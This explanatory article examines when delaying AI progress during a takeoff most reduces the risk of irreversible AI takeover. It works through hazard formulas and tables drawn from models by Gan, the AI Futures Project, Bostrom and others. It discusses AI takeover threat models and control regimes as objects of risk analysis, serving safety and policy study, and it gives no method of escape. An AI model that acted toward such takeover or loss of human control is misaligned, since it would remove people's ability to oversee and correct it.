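# The safety value of delaying AI progress at different stages of takeoff

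## What delaying AI progress means and what the stages of takeoff are

Delaying AI progress means making more capable AI systems arrive later than they would if developers kept to their usual pace. Those who favour delay mostly want time for researchers to learn how to keep powerful systems under human control, and for governments and companies to prepare. But delay also postpones the benefits of better AI and may let a rival take the lead. Anyone who can delay progress by only a limited amount, say a year, has to choose when to use that time. A month of delay while AI is still a tool used by human researchers may be worth much more or much less than a month when AI does most of the research itself.

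### Takeoff and its two milestones

Takeoff is a period in which AI progress speeds up because AI does the research that produces better AI. A stronger model writes code faster and chooses better experiments, so its successor arrives sooner and does research faster still. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), a simulation of this feedback by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, splits takeoff into three stages. In the first, AI takes over the coding. In the second, it develops "research taste", the skill of picking directions and experiments and learning from the results, until it matches the best human researcher. In the third, AI improves AI without needing human researchers.

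The takeoff period here starts with the *Automated Coder*, an AI that fully automates software engineering. The group's test is whether such a system, placed in a present-day AI company with 5 percent of its computing power, could do as much as all the company's human coders working without AI. The period ends with *top-expert-dominating AI*, which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The test for this stage is whether the system could automate 95 percent of the remote jobs in today's United States, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. The group uses "superintelligence" for a later stage.

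Nobody knows how strong the feedback will be. It could be limited because ideas get harder to find and even very fast coders have to wait for experiments that need scarce computing power. With the median settings in the AI Futures Project's simulation, each doubling of AI's boost to research would take 20 percent longer than the one before if better research taste were the only driver. In 38 percent of simulated cases, the doublings get shorter instead. Only some of the inputs rest on data, and the AI Futures Project calls the rest intuitive guesses. One of its forecasters put the chance of getting from the Automated Coder to superintelligence at 30 percent in under a year and 60 percent in under three. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, adds that extreme versions of the process may be hard to detect or rule out in advance.

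If the feedback is strong, AI capability grows much more in some months of takeoff than in others. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economist's model of the takeoff period, includes an 18-month case. Compute (the chips and data centres that AI runs on) doubles every six months, in line with the measured growth of training compute since the early 2010s, and so rises eightfold. Two further inputs are assumptions: research speed grows with the square root of compute, and a model at the end of the period does research ten times as fast as one at the start with the same compute. Research therefore speeds up by √8 × 10, or about 28 times. Capability rises slowly for a year and then rapidly, covering the top half of Gan's capability index in the last three months.

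### The running example

Gan's 18 months come from a worked example in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026. In that example, takeoff lasts 18 months at *full speed*, meaning that developers use compute as they usually do and without restraint. A full-speed takeoff carries a 75 percent chance of irreversible AI takeover. The chance falls to about 40 percent under a "safety-case" regime, in which outside assessors with employee-level access estimate how much risk each company is about to run, and the government caps that risk.

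The example also needs a figure for how long the United States could delay before China caught up. The AI Futures Project estimates that the American *lead* over China, meaning how far ahead the front-runner is, is four to eight months. But it thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. Much Chinese progress comes from training on the outputs of American models and from using algorithms that Americans discovered, and a halt would cut off the supply of both. The example uses this longer figure, the *rival's catch-up time*, as the amount of delay available.

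All these numbers are judgments. The group offers the 18 months, the 75 percent and the 40 percent "for the sake of example" and says it is highly uncertain about the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment (making AI pursue the goals its developers intend). Other people put the danger much lower. Gan cites a forecasting team's estimate of 25 percent for misaligned AI takeover by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent.

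### Pause, slowdown and later start

A *pause* halts capability research for a set period, though developers can still serve customers and study their existing models. A *slowdown* lets capability research continue at a reduced pace, for instance because a rule limits it to a small share of a company's compute. Restraint before the Automated Coder exists makes takeoff start later.

Suppose that at full speed the Automated Coder would arrive in January 2029, within the 2027 to 2030 range of the group's median forecasts, and top-expert-dominating AI in July 2030. A year of delay moves the second date to July 2031 in all three cases, but the extra months land in different places:

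| Form of delay | Automated Coder | Length of takeoff period | Where the extra year goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later start | January 2030 | 18 months | Models weaker than the Automated Coder |
| Pause at the first milestone | January 2029 | 30 months | The Automated Coder itself |
| Slowdown during takeoff | January 2029 | 30 months | Many levels of capability |

The table oversimplifies by treating a year of restraint as a year of delay. During a pause, compute and ideas can build up unused. This *overhang* allows faster progress afterwards, and the resulting *post-pause catch-up* recovers part of the delay. The AI Futures Project expects early restraint to add time before the Automated Coder and, to a lesser degree, to lengthen takeoff. Whether that is a good trade-off depends on which capability levels are dangerous.

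### Hazard and safety knowledge

*Hazard*, which lets us compare the danger of different months, is the current chance per month of a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. Catastrophe here means an irreversible loss of human control over AI. *Cumulative hazard* is hazard added up over a period, so a hazard of 0.01 a month for a year gives a cumulative hazard of 0.12. A cumulative hazard of H gives a catastrophe probability of 1 − e^(−H), which is about 11 percent when H is 0.12.

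Cumulative hazard is useful here because, unlike probability, it can be added across successive periods. If two successive periods each carry a 50 percent chance of catastrophe, the chance of surviving both is 25 percent, so the total chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. Each period contributes a hazard of ln 2, about 0.69, and the sum is ln 4, about 1.39. The full-speed takeoff in the running example, with its 75 percent chance of catastrophe, therefore has a cumulative hazard of 1.39, while the 40 percent chance under the safety-case regime corresponds to 0.51. The regime lowers the probability of catastrophe by 35 percentage points and the cumulative hazard by 63 percent.

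The same arithmetic shows a weakness in the example, whose monthly rate fits only an 18-month takeoff. The AI Futures Project converts its 40 percent into an average of roughly 1 percent a month for each of three frontier companies. Dividing 0.51 by three companies and 18 months gives about 0.95 percent. But a regime that used the whole year of available delay would stretch takeoff to 30 months, and the average would then have to be about 0.6 percent to match the same 40 percent.

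Delay acts differently on two kinds of hazard, a distinction that Gan takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's work of 2014. *State hazard* comes from running a model at a particular capability level, so it builds up for as long as the developer stays at that level. If a model carries 0.01 a month, six months of use add 0.06 and twelve months add 0.12. *Step hazard* comes from moving up to a stronger model, which may behave in ways nobody has seen before, so it depends on how far capability rises. A jump in capability that carries 0.1 carries it whether the company takes two months over the jump or ten. (These figures are only illustrations. In Gan's scenario each kind makes up half of the full-speed hazard, which is again an assumption.)

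Delay by itself therefore increases total risk. A slowdown spreads the same capability jumps over more months, so it adds state hazard (the risk that builds up while a model is running) without reducing step hazard (the risk from each jump). A pause suspends step hazard only while it lasts, because the jumps still lie ahead, and state hazard keeps accumulating because the current model is still running.

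*Safety knowledge* can make delay worthwhile. It is the accumulated results of safety research, measured by how much they lower hazard. Gan treats it as a stock that research adds to and that keeps protecting later models. Adding ln 2 to the stock halves all subsequent hazard. For example, a test that catches deception in this year's model can also screen next year's, if it still works there. *Transfer* is the share of safety knowledge that still protects after models have become stronger. The *safety yield* is the knowledge that one month of research adds. Nobody has measured it in units of hazard, so any number for it is a judgment. The *value of a month* is the cumulative hazard that one more month of delay removes, minus the hazard it adds.

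Gan's baseline counts hazard only during the takeoff period, which affects everything built on the running example. It assumes that the danger ends once top-expert-dominating AI arrives, perhaps because such a system, if still under control, could help align its successors.

### How the question arose

Until late 2022, people who feared an AI catastrophe mostly worked on making AI safe and seldom on delaying it. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, argued that they had dismissed delay without much thought. Grace's idea of slowing included lowering the general speed of progress, moving effort away from riskier lines of work, and halting some kinds of work until there is strong confidence in their safety. Grace answered the charge that restraint is radical by listing valuable technologies that people have held back for safety or ethical reasons, including human cloning and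 geoengineering.

One of the objections Grace had already collected was about timing. Some people thought safety work goes best just before the dangerous system exists, in which case the right plan might be to get as close to that system as possible and then stop.

During 2023, this objection to slowing grew into a theory of when to slow. Its proponents called the final period before dangerous systems "crunch time" and argued that an extra month then is worth more than an extra month earlier. Researchers would have powerful models to study and work with, decision-makers would see the risks more clearly, and a company would have longer to make a particular model safe. Pausing too soon might even do harm, because it could use up the leading companies' lead and be followed by faster progress when time matters more.

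The argument came up again that September in *AI Pause Debate (2023)*, a series of Effective Altruism Forum posts on the benefits and drawbacks of pausing or slowing some kinds of AI development. Some participants doubted that newer systems would make safety research much more productive. Others asked how anyone would know that crunch time had begun.

By the summer of 2026, the term in use had changed from "pausing" AI development to "pacing" it. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported on a statement in which employees asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, should one become necessary. In its response to the statement, the AI Futures Project took pacing to mean moderating when AI above a specified capability level is developed.

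### Which month is worth most

Later writers use different terms but still prefer late delay. The AI Futures Project cares most about slowing down late in the intelligence explosion because it thinks going too fast is riskier then, and because smarter AI can help with alignment and governance, which makes the added time more productive. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) expects moderate progress on safety while researchers have only precursors to study. Once they have the real system and can probe it, he expects a "safety windfall": weeks or months of very rapid progress, then perhaps a year of fast progress, then diminishing returns. This schedule is an assumption of his model. He recommends moving quickly to the point where researchers have the real system and pausing briefly there.

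Gan finds the opposite order within the takeoff period. Using the AI Futures Project's numbers, and assuming a constant safety yield and full transfer, Gan finds that a month of delay is most valuable at the very start. Its value then falls, and after about month 16 of 18 an extra month adds more hazard than it removes. By then the current model is dangerous to keep running, and little future danger remains for new knowledge to reduce.

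Some of this conflict is only apparent, because the arguments compare different periods. The crunch-time argument compares months well before dangerous systems with months close to them, whereas Gan compares earlier and later months inside takeoff and does not estimate the value of months before the Automated Coder. A month at the Automated Coder could be worth more than both a month two years earlier and a month one year later. Bostrom's position is harder to place because he declines to define his threshold precisely. He and Gan can both be right if it lies near the Automated Coder, but they disagree about the final months if it lies near top-expert-dominating AI.

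The AI Futures Project's claim cannot be reconciled in this way, because it favours the months that Gan ranks lowest. The disagreement is about how much more productive stronger models make safety research, and how quickly earlier results become outdated. Gan's variations suggest that both effects are needed for a much later pause to be best. If the yield of safety research triples over the takeoff period, the best point to start a twelve-month pause is still the Automated Coder. If half of the safety knowledge also becomes outdated over that period, the best start moves to about month nine.

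## How the safety value of one month of delay is calculated

Suppose a developer halts capability research for a month during takeoff while its safety researchers keep working, then carries on as it would have done anyway. The delay adds hazard because the current model runs for a month longer, but it also removes hazard from every later stage, which the developer reaches with an extra month of safety knowledge. The value of the month is the hazard removed minus the hazard added, and Gan derives a formula for it that applies at any date in the takeoff period.

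The formula holds only if the one-month delay doesn't change the developer's pace through each later level of capability or the share of its compute devoted to safety. A real developer might go faster after a pause because its stock of chips has grown. Gan leaves that out at first to isolate the value of the time itself.

### The formula

Three quantities go into it:

- *m* is the safety knowledge that the month adds. A stock of knowledge S multiplies hazard by e^(−S), so adding m multiplies all later hazard by e^(−m). For small m, this is a cut of roughly the fraction m. In the running example m is 0.086, so one month of safety research takes about 8 percent off all later hazard.
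- *A* is the hazard still ahead, meaning the cumulative hazard between now and the end of takeoff if the developer does not pause. It includes both state and step hazard. At the Automated Coder it is the whole 1.386 that corresponds to a 75 percent chance of catastrophe.
- *w* is the hazard of standing still: the monthly state hazard of the current model, given the safety knowledge that exists so far. Step hazard does not enter, because it stops during a pause. At the Automated Coder w is 0.00235 a month.

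A month's pause removes about mA of later hazard and adds w, so

value of a month = mA − w.

At the start of takeoff this gives 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.00235, or about 0.117. The second term is small because the Automated Coder is not very dangerous to leave running. Multiplying the result by the chance of getting through takeoff safely, which is 25 percent here, converts it to a probability. One month of delay at the start therefore lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 3 percentage points.

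All three numbers come from assumptions, not measurements. The 1.386 is converted from a probability that the AI Futures Project assumed for its example, and Gan derives the other two from further assumptions.

### Pauses of several months

A longer pause needs an exact version of the formula, because each month of research leaves less hazard for the next month to reduce. Multiplying the one-month reduction of 0.117 by twelve gives 1.40, which is more than the initial hazard.

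Take a pause of δ months. The hazard of standing still begins at w and falls as knowledge builds up, reaching we^(−mu) after u months. Added up over the pause, that comes to w(1 − e^(−mδ))/m. When the pause ends, the developer has mδ more knowledge than it would have had, so the hazard ahead falls from A to Ae^(−mδ), a saving of (1 − e^(−mδ))A. Subtracting the added hazard from the saving gives

reduction in cumulative hazard = [(1 − e^(−mδ))/m] × (mA − w).

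The term in brackets is the length of the pause in "effective months", which is 7.48 for a twelve-month pause at m = 0.086. The pause therefore removes 7.48 × 0.117, or about 0.875, from the cumulative hazard, which falls from 1.386 to 0.511. This lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to 40 percent. Only 0.018 of the remaining hazard comes from waiting for a year with the Automated Coder running.

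The hazard removed by each month of the pause falls from about 0.112 in the first month to 0.043 in the twelfth. The reduction in probability falls much less, from 3.0 to 2.5 percentage points, because a given cut in hazard changes the probability more when less hazard remains. The last months therefore look nearly as valuable as the first if the pause's value is reported only in probability, and much less valuable if it is reported only in hazard.

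The bracket is always positive, so under these assumptions a pause of any length lowers risk if mA is greater than w on the day the pause begins, and raises it if mA is smaller.

### How the value falls during takeoff

The table below applies the formula to Gan's scenario at five dates on the full-speed path. The last column shows the total chance of catastrophe if the developer pauses for twelve months from that date, compared with 75 percent without a pause.

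| Month of takeoff | Hazard still ahead (A) | Removed by one month (mA) | Added by one month (w) | Value of the month | Risk with a 12-month pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.386 | 0.119 | 0.002 | 0.117 | 40% |
| 6 | 1.344 | 0.116 | 0.005 | 0.111 | 43% |
| 12 | 1.229 | 0.106 | 0.018 | 0.088 | 52% |
| 15 | 1.048 | 0.090 | 0.051 | 0.039 | 67% |
| 17 | 0.661 | 0.057 | 0.183 | −0.126 | 90% |

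The value falls throughout and turns negative at month 15.9, for two reasons. First, the later the delay starts, the more dangerous the model the developer would be pausing at. By month 17, w is almost 80 times its starting value. Second, the developer has already trained a series of stronger models. Knowledge that arrives later cannot reduce the step hazard of training them, so less hazard remains for it to reduce.

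The value of a month of delay falls only because capability rises, not because time passes. Running the same model for another month leaves less hazard ahead, which makes new knowledge less useful, but the research done in that month also makes the model safer to hold. These two effects cancel exactly when the safety yield is constant and the safety share does not change. In this scenario, capability rises slowly for a year and then very fast, so the value falls slowly for a year and then very fast.

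The case for pausing at the start is weaker than the ranking alone suggests. Beginning a year-long pause six months into takeoff leaves the risk about 3 percentage points higher than beginning it immediately, and waiting twelve months leaves it about 12 points higher. Pausing immediately nearly halves the risk, but pausing after seventeen months raises it. In this scenario, avoiding a start in the last few months matters far more than starting in the first. A modest improvement in the safety yield, or some loss of early knowledge, could outweigh the advantage of starting immediately.

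The date at which the value turns negative also depends on how the developer uses its compute during the pause. Gan assumes that half of all compute normally goes to capability research and 5 percent to safety. Moving the research half into safety gives safety eleven times as much compute, but with Gan's assumed diminishing returns, learning becomes only 2.16 times as fast. A month at the start is then worth 0.255, and the value stays positive until month 16.7. If all compute serves customers instead, learning continues at half its usual speed, because Gan assumes that half of it comes from work that needs no dedicated compute, such as studying models already in use. The value then turns negative at month 14.8. Learning more than four times as fast extends the period in which a pause is worthwhile by less than two months, because the hazard of standing still is by then rising too steeply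 for faster learning to offset it for longer.

A slowdown spreads its extra time over many levels of capability, so its value is a kind of average. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculates this value by dividing the change in cumulative hazard by the months of delay. Starting from full speed, a slight slowdown that lasts the whole takeoff period reduces cumulative hazard by 0.083 per month of delay, compared with 0.117 for a short pause at the start. The slowdown's figure is lower because some of the added time goes to late models that are dangerous to keep running. This kind of delay is also hard to get, because halving the compute for capability research delays the end of takeoff only from month 18 to about month 22.

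### When safety research achieves nothing

If safety research adds no knowledge, m is zero and the value of a month is −w, so a pause only adds hazard.

The harm from a pause depends on when it starts. Suppose safety research is useless and progress at full speed still carries a 75 percent risk. A twelve-month pause at the start of takeoff then adds 12 × 0.00235, or 0.028, to cumulative hazard and raises the risk to 75.7 percent. The same pause at month 15 adds 0.62 and raises the risk to 86.5 percent.

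A slowdown fails for the same reason. Gan considers a rule that limits capability research to 7.7 percent of compute, which stretches takeoff from 18 months to 30. With useless safety research, the extra state hazard raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. (An early pause can escape this result outside the benchmark, because compute that grows in the meantime lets the developer pass through the dangerous later levels more quickly.)

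Safety research does not have to be very productive to justify an early pause. The value of a month's delay is positive whenever m is greater than w/A, and this threshold rises steeply during takeoff. At the start it is 0.0017, about a fiftieth of the yield in Gan's scenario, so a research programme that removed one five-hundredth of later hazard each month would be enough. The threshold is about a sixth of the scenario's yield at month 12 and more than half at month 15. At month 17 it is 0.277, which even a developer that puts all its compute into safety could not reach, since the fastest learning in the scenario is 0.236 a month.

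So on these numbers, doubting that safety research achieves much is a strong reason to oppose a late pause but only a weak reason to oppose an early one. Doubters can still object to an early pause because of delayed benefits or a lost lead, which the formula leaves out.

### What the result depends on

Gan assumes the fall in risk from 75 percent to 40 percent. Nobody has measured the safety yield, so Gan chooses the value of m for which a year's pause at the start of takeoff leaves a 40 percent risk. The formula would return 20 or 60 percent if m were chosen to match those figures instead.

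Even the link to the AI Futures Project's judgment is loose. The group's 40 percent figure is for its safety-case regime, which Gan treats as equivalent to a twelve-month pause at the Automated Coder milestone with compute held constant. Gan acknowledges that this is a modelling assumption. If the regime's outside assessors would also lower risk in other ways, such as by catching careless deployments, the fitted yield counts that reduction as a result of safety research.

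The model is more informative about how the value of a month's delay changes with the date than about its size. Suppose the risk after a year's pause at the start were 57 percent rather than 40 percent. The implied yield would be half as large, a month at the start would be worth 0.057, and the value would turn negative at month 14.8. Every month would be worth less, but the months would still rank in the same order by value.

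That order depends on two other assumptions. The first is that three quarters of the full-speed hazard falls in the upper half of the capability scale, which the developer crosses in the last three months. The second is that the hazard is half state hazard and half step hazard at every date on the full-speed path. Gan's companion paper lists both as assumed, whereas the yield and the overall level of hazard are fitted to the AI Futures Project's judgments.

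The even split has a large effect on the final months. Late in takeoff, a full-speed developer spends very little time with any one model, so the danger per month has to be extremely high for state hazard to make up half the danger in that time. This is largely why w rises about 250-fold between the start and the end of takeoff. A factor of 9 comes from the greater danger of each step up the capability scale, and a factor of 28 comes from the developer moving faster. If state hazard were a tenth of the total, with the rest of the scenario unchanged, the value of a month would stay positive until shortly after month 17. A late pause looks bad in the scenario mainly because Gan assumes that an advanced model is very dangerous merely to keep running. Someone who thinks a company could lock down such a model and study it safely should reject that assumption and most of the case against pausing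 late.

In one set of reruns, Gan lowers the full-speed risk to 25, 10 or 5 percent and assumes that a year's pause still removes the same proportion of the hazard. A and w then shrink by the same factor and m does not change, so the value of a month's delay changes in size but turns negative on the same date. With a full-speed risk of 25 percent, a year's pause at the start leaves a risk of 10 percent, and the first month is worth about 1.8 percentage points. With a full-speed risk of 5 percent, the pause leaves 1.9 percent, and the first month is worth about 0.4 points. Someone who puts the risk at 5 percent can therefore accept the whole argument about timing and still value the year's pause at only 3.1 percentage points, about an eleventh of the 35 points that the AI Futures Project's numbers imply.

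Another rerun doubles the length of takeoff to 36 months. The fitted yield hardly changes, at 0.084 a month, and the start of takeoff remains the best time to pause if the yield is constant and all knowledge transfers. Gan calls this a slow case. The AI Futures Project's median forecasts for this period are 9 to 18 months, but its 90th percentiles range from 3.6 to 15.5 years, so a 36-month takeoff is well within what the forecasters consider possible.

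The assumption that danger ends with takeoff matters more. If danger continues afterwards, A no longer shrinks towards zero, because knowledge gained in the last months of takeoff still reduces later risk. Gan tries two versions, keeping the total risk at 75 percent in both. In the first, a quarter of the cumulative hazard comes after takeoff, and by Gan's equations the value of a month of delay turns negative at about month 16.4 instead of 15.9. In the second, the finished system starts with the same state hazard it had on the last day of takeoff, which declines only as safety research continues. More than four fifths of the danger then comes after takeoff, and the value of delay stays positive until the end of takeoff. The first month is still worth the most in both versions, but delaying the later stages becomes much more valuable. A cap on monthly hazard, which mostly delays those stages,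 lowers the chance of catastrophe by 52 percentage points in the second version, compared with 10.5 in the original scenario.

### Earlier ways of weighing delay

An earlier, simpler model has the same trade-off as Gan's formula but reduces takeoff to the single decision of when to switch on a superintelligent system. Each year of waiting carries a fixed chance r that something else, such as an engineered pandemic, wipes out humanity first. But waiting also gives researchers time, so the chance q that the system is misaligned and causes extinction falls by a fraction λ a year. Waiting improves the odds of survival as long as λq/(1 − q) is greater than r, so the best time to launch is when q has fallen to r/(r + λ).

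If research cuts the launch risk by 10 percent a year and the background risk is 0.1 percent a year, humanity should launch once the launch risk falls to about 1 percent. A government that faced a 1 percent annual chance of its own destruction, and cared only about itself, would launch at 9 percent. Better safety methods could therefore backfire by bringing the risk low enough for such a government to launch when humanity as a whole would do better to wait.

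Here λq/(1 − q) corresponds to mA, and r to w. In the one-decision model, the danger of waiting comes from the rest of the world and stays constant, so waiting stops being worthwhile only because the launch risk falls. In Gan's model, the danger comes from AI that is already running, and it grows with every advance. Background risks would hardly change Gan's results. A risk of 0.1 percent a year is about 0.00008 a month, which would raise even the low w at the start of takeoff by less than 4 percent.

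*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024), an economic model of technology and human survival, poses a more serious challenge to delay. It separates risk that accumulates with time (state hazard) from risk that accumulates with progress (step hazard), and concludes that people who care about long-term survival should often welcome faster progress.

Their argument about state risk assumes that the hazard depends only on a civilisation's level of technology. Moving twice as fast then halves the time spent at each level, and so halves the risk incurred there. Faster progress is therefore better if technology eventually makes the world safe, and makes no difference if it never does, because catastrophe is then certain at any speed. Permanent stagnation at a risky level is the worst choice, because even a small hazard adds up without limit. The effect of a limited acceleration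 can be small, though. In their illustrative simulation, jumping ten years ahead raises the chance of long-run survival by 0.7 percentage points, from about 65 percent.

For risk that comes from progress itself, the effect of a slowdown on total risk depends on how the monthly hazard changes with speed. If progress becomes twice as fast, the danger lasts half as long, so total risk falls if the monthly hazard less than doubles, stays the same if it exactly doubles, and rises if it more than doubles. Under Gan's step hazard, it exactly doubles. If hazard rose faster than that, perhaps because a company training models in quick succession has no time to test them, a slowdown would make the jumps themselves safer, but a pause followed by a return to the old pace would not. Complete stagnation would remove this kind of risk, since the dangerous technologies would never arrive.

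Another reason Trammell and Aschenbrenner favour speed is that richer societies are willing to give up more consumption for safety. Hazard therefore rises at first and falls later, and growth brings the safer period closer. This effect strengthens their conclusion over decades or centuries, but much less over an 18-month takeoff, when companies and governments would have little time to turn new wealth into better protection. The revised paper, *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), finds that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and may easily be high.

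Gan can accept all of this accounting and still find that delay lowers risk, because Gan's model, unlike the basic state-risk argument, includes safety knowledge that grows with every month of research, whether or not capability advances. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show how much this can matter with an example in which hazard rises with technology but falls as safety tools and policies improve on a fixed timetable, however fast technology advances. Enough acceleration then takes the chance of survival from positive to zero, because technology advances faster than safety improves.

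Much of the disagreement is therefore about what safety progress depends on. If researchers can keep learning from existing models, a month of delay gives them a month's worth of protection, and mA can be large. But if they learn mainly from studying new, stronger models, pausing capability progress also slows safety research, and m may be close to zero for much of an early pause.

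## Why a month near the threshold may produce more safety research

Opponents of early pauses argue that a delay is worth only as much as the research people can do while it lasts. In one of their thought experiments, governments halt all chip production for a year in 2003 to delay AI. The halt would have done almost nothing for alignment, because nobody had a system resembling today's models to study and very few people were working on the problem. It would have delayed everything that followed, including the safety research, by a year. Some would say the same of a halt in 2013 or even 2018.

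In terms of Gan's formula, the safety yield m was close to zero in 2003, whereas the baseline holds it constant throughout takeoff. The example is convincing about 2003 but is weaker evidence about a pause today, because researchers now have capable models to study and part of the rise in yield has already happened. Choosing between a month now and a month at the Automated Coder requires knowing how much further the yield will rise, which depends on what makes it rise.

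### Where the extra research would come from

The strongest reason to expect more safety research from a month near the threshold is that researchers can study the system itself. Until AGI (artificial general intelligence, Bostrom's term for that system) exists, researchers don't know its final algorithms or architecture, which limits what they can test. Once they have the system, they can run it in confinement, look for ways it fails while raising its capabilities slowly, and build oversight for that particular model. This access adds less if the system is much like earlier models but larger, because researchers will already have learned a good deal of what they need.

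AI can also do some of the safety research. A system that fully automates software engineering can write the code for safety experiments, and a developer can run as many copies of the system as the available chips allow. *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* (Dickens, 2026) lists this as one of two reasons people give for waiting to pause until AI reaches human level. The other is that AI won't be catastrophically dangerous before then. Even if that is true, it is a poor reason to wait, because an early pause works mainly by reducing later danger.

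Safety research may also have more people and money near the threshold, because as AI becomes more capable, more people take the danger seriously, and companies and governments fund more research. But a government that could impose an earlier pause could also fund more researchers during it, and a developer could move its idle capability staff to safety. The field's growth is therefore only a weak reason to wait, even though it makes later months likely to be more productive.

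Researchers can study a stronger model during a delay between its training and release, but not if a ban on starting large training runs prevents developers from building it. Bostrom's brief pause would ideally come after training, before developers fully scale up the system or release it generally.

### A model with a burst of safety progress

Bostrom's multiphase model quantifies this idea. Phase 1 runs from now until developers could deploy AGI. Phase 2 is a deliberate pause between that point and release at scale. In most runs, he fixes the length of Phase 1 at 0, 5, 10 or 20 years, because that length depends largely on technical difficulty and competitive investment. Company leaders or policymakers could choose the length of the pause more freely.

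Safety research lowers the risk in both phases, but at different speeds. Risk here means the chance that launching AGI at a given moment causes a catastrophe. The phase lengths and yearly rates in the table are Bostrom's assumptions, and the last two columns are calculated from them.

| Stage | Length | Yearly fall in risk | Monthly fall in risk | Share of risk left at end of stage, if AGI exists now |
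|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AGI (moderate) | 0 to 20 years | 5% or 10% | 0.4% or 0.9% | – |
| Very rapid | 0.3 years | 70% | 9.5% | 70% |
| Fast | 1 year | 25% | 2.4% | 52% |
| Moderate again | 5 years | 5% or 10% | 0.4% or 0.9% | 40% or 31% |
| Very slow | No limit | 2% | 0.2% | – |

To combine the stages, Bostrom converts each yearly fall g into a continuous rate, r = −ln(1 − g), multiplies it by the years spent in that stage, and adds up the results. If the total is R, a starting risk of p₀ has fallen to

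p = p₀e^(−R).

R corresponds to the stock of safety knowledge in Gan's model, but it scales the probability of a catastrophe at launch rather than a monthly hazard, so the two sets of numbers are only roughly comparable. Bostrom's rates are 0.004 to 0.009 a month before AGI, 0.100 in the very rapid stage and 0.024 in the fast one. Gan's constant yield of 0.086 is close to Bostrom's highest rate and ten to twenty times his rate before AGI.

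On these assumptions, safety research advances as much in the first 3.6 months with AGI as in seven earlier years at 5 percent a year, or nearly three and a half years at 10 percent. But after 1.3 years, another month adds no more progress than a month before AGI, if the moderate rates are the same, and after 6.3 years it adds less.

The next table gives the best pauses in three of Bostrom's eight scenarios, with a moderate rate of 5 percent a year before and after the burst. The starting risk is the chance of catastrophe if someone launched AGI today. In the last column, the planner can also shorten Phase 1, even to zero.

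| Starting risk | Pause if AGI exists now | Pause if AGI is 5 years away | Pause if AGI is 10 years away | Time from now to launch if the planner can shorten a 5-year Phase 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.6 months | 3.6 months | 1.2 months | 3.6 months |
| 20% | 1.3 years | 9.4 months | 3.6 months | 1.3 years |
| 50% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 80% | 6.3 years | 2.2 years | 1.3 years | 7.2 years |

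Pauses get shorter when AGI is further away because research in the meantime has already reduced the risk. Ten years at 5 percent, for example, bring a 20 percent risk down to 12 percent before the pause begins. In the three columns of pauses, nine of the twelve entries end exactly where one of the assumed stages ends. The model is therefore not much of a guide to whether a pause should last four months or fifteen, since a different guess about when the burst fades would move the answer with it. (In a variant where safety tests also reveal how risky the system is, the best pause depends on the results.)

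### Why the model can favour hurrying first

Suppose launch is five years away and the starting risk is 50 percent. If AGI arrives only at the end, research that cuts the risk by 5 percent a year lowers it to 39 percent by launch. If developers instead reach AGI after 3.7 years and study it for the remaining 1.3, the risk falls to 22 percent, because the same five years now include the burst of faster safety research that begins once there is an AGI to study.

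This is the safety argument for hurrying, but it works only if the time saved before AGI is used for the pause. A company that speeds up and then launches immediately because a competitor is close behind loses years of moderate progress without getting the pause.

In the last column of the table, the starting risk is 50 percent and AGI is five years away by default. The best plan on Bostrom's measure is then to skip Phase 1 entirely, pause for 1.3 years and launch, even though this is riskier than keeping the five years and adding the same pause. By his equations, the risk at launch is 26 percent under this plan, compared with 20 percent under the slower one.

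### What the model counts besides safety

Bostrom prefers the hurried plan because he maximises the expected length and quality of life of people now alive, rather than minimising the risk of catastrophe. These people have about 40 years left on average, and would have about 1,400 if a successful superintelligence cut everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old. At his assumed death rate of 1 in 40 a year, about 12 percent of them would die during the five extra years that the slower plan takes, which outweighs six extra percentage points of risk that everyone dies. He also discounts future years at 3 percent and assumes that life after a successful launch is twice as good.

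These values explain why the best plan can include launching at a risk of 26 percent. By then the burst is over, and another year of research would reduce the risk by only 1.3 percentage points, while 2.5 percent of people would die in the meantime. Someone who cared only about avoiding catastrophe would never shorten Phase 1 in this model, and would keep waiting as long as research reduced the risk at all.

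In Bostrom's model, the best length for a pause depends heavily on how much is lost by waiting. If AGI exists now and the starting risk is 50 percent, the best pause is 1.3 years. With the same assumptions about safety research, it rises to 6.3 years if medicine has already cut the death rate to 1 in 1,400 a year, and to 14.9 years if Bostrom also halves the discount rate.

The model also leaves out most of the danger that drives Gan's results. In Bostrom's basic version, an unreleased AGI harms no one, so the state hazard of holding it is zero. He also tries a case in which the world becomes more dangerous once AGI is possible, doubling the death rate. For a starting risk of 20 percent, the best pause then falls from 1.3 years to 6.6 months. The added hazard is about 0.002 a month, which is close to the state hazard at the start of Gan's takeoff but far below the level near its end. If Gan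 is even roughly right about late systems, a long pause with one of them would be unwise even with a burst of safety progress.

A commenter on LessWrong, an online forum where Bostrom also posted the paper, calculated how much longer people could delay launch if they gave up a little for future generations. The calculation used Bostrom's simplest timing model, which has no burst, with a starting risk of 20 percent that falls by 10 percent a year. People now alive do best by launching after eight months, which gives them an average of 1,120 more years of life. If they accept 10 percent less than that, they can wait eleven years, and the risk at launch drops from about 19 percent to about 6 percent.

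Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, rejects the evaluation. He argues that people care about future generations and much else besides the length and quality of their own lives. He guesses, without citing a survey, that most people would find it absurd to accept even a 1 percent chance of an AI apocalypse for the prospect of living to 1,000. He also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent, and he wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence. He worries that policymakers will read Bostrom's paper as advice, while Bostrom can always reply that he was only working out what one ethical view implies.

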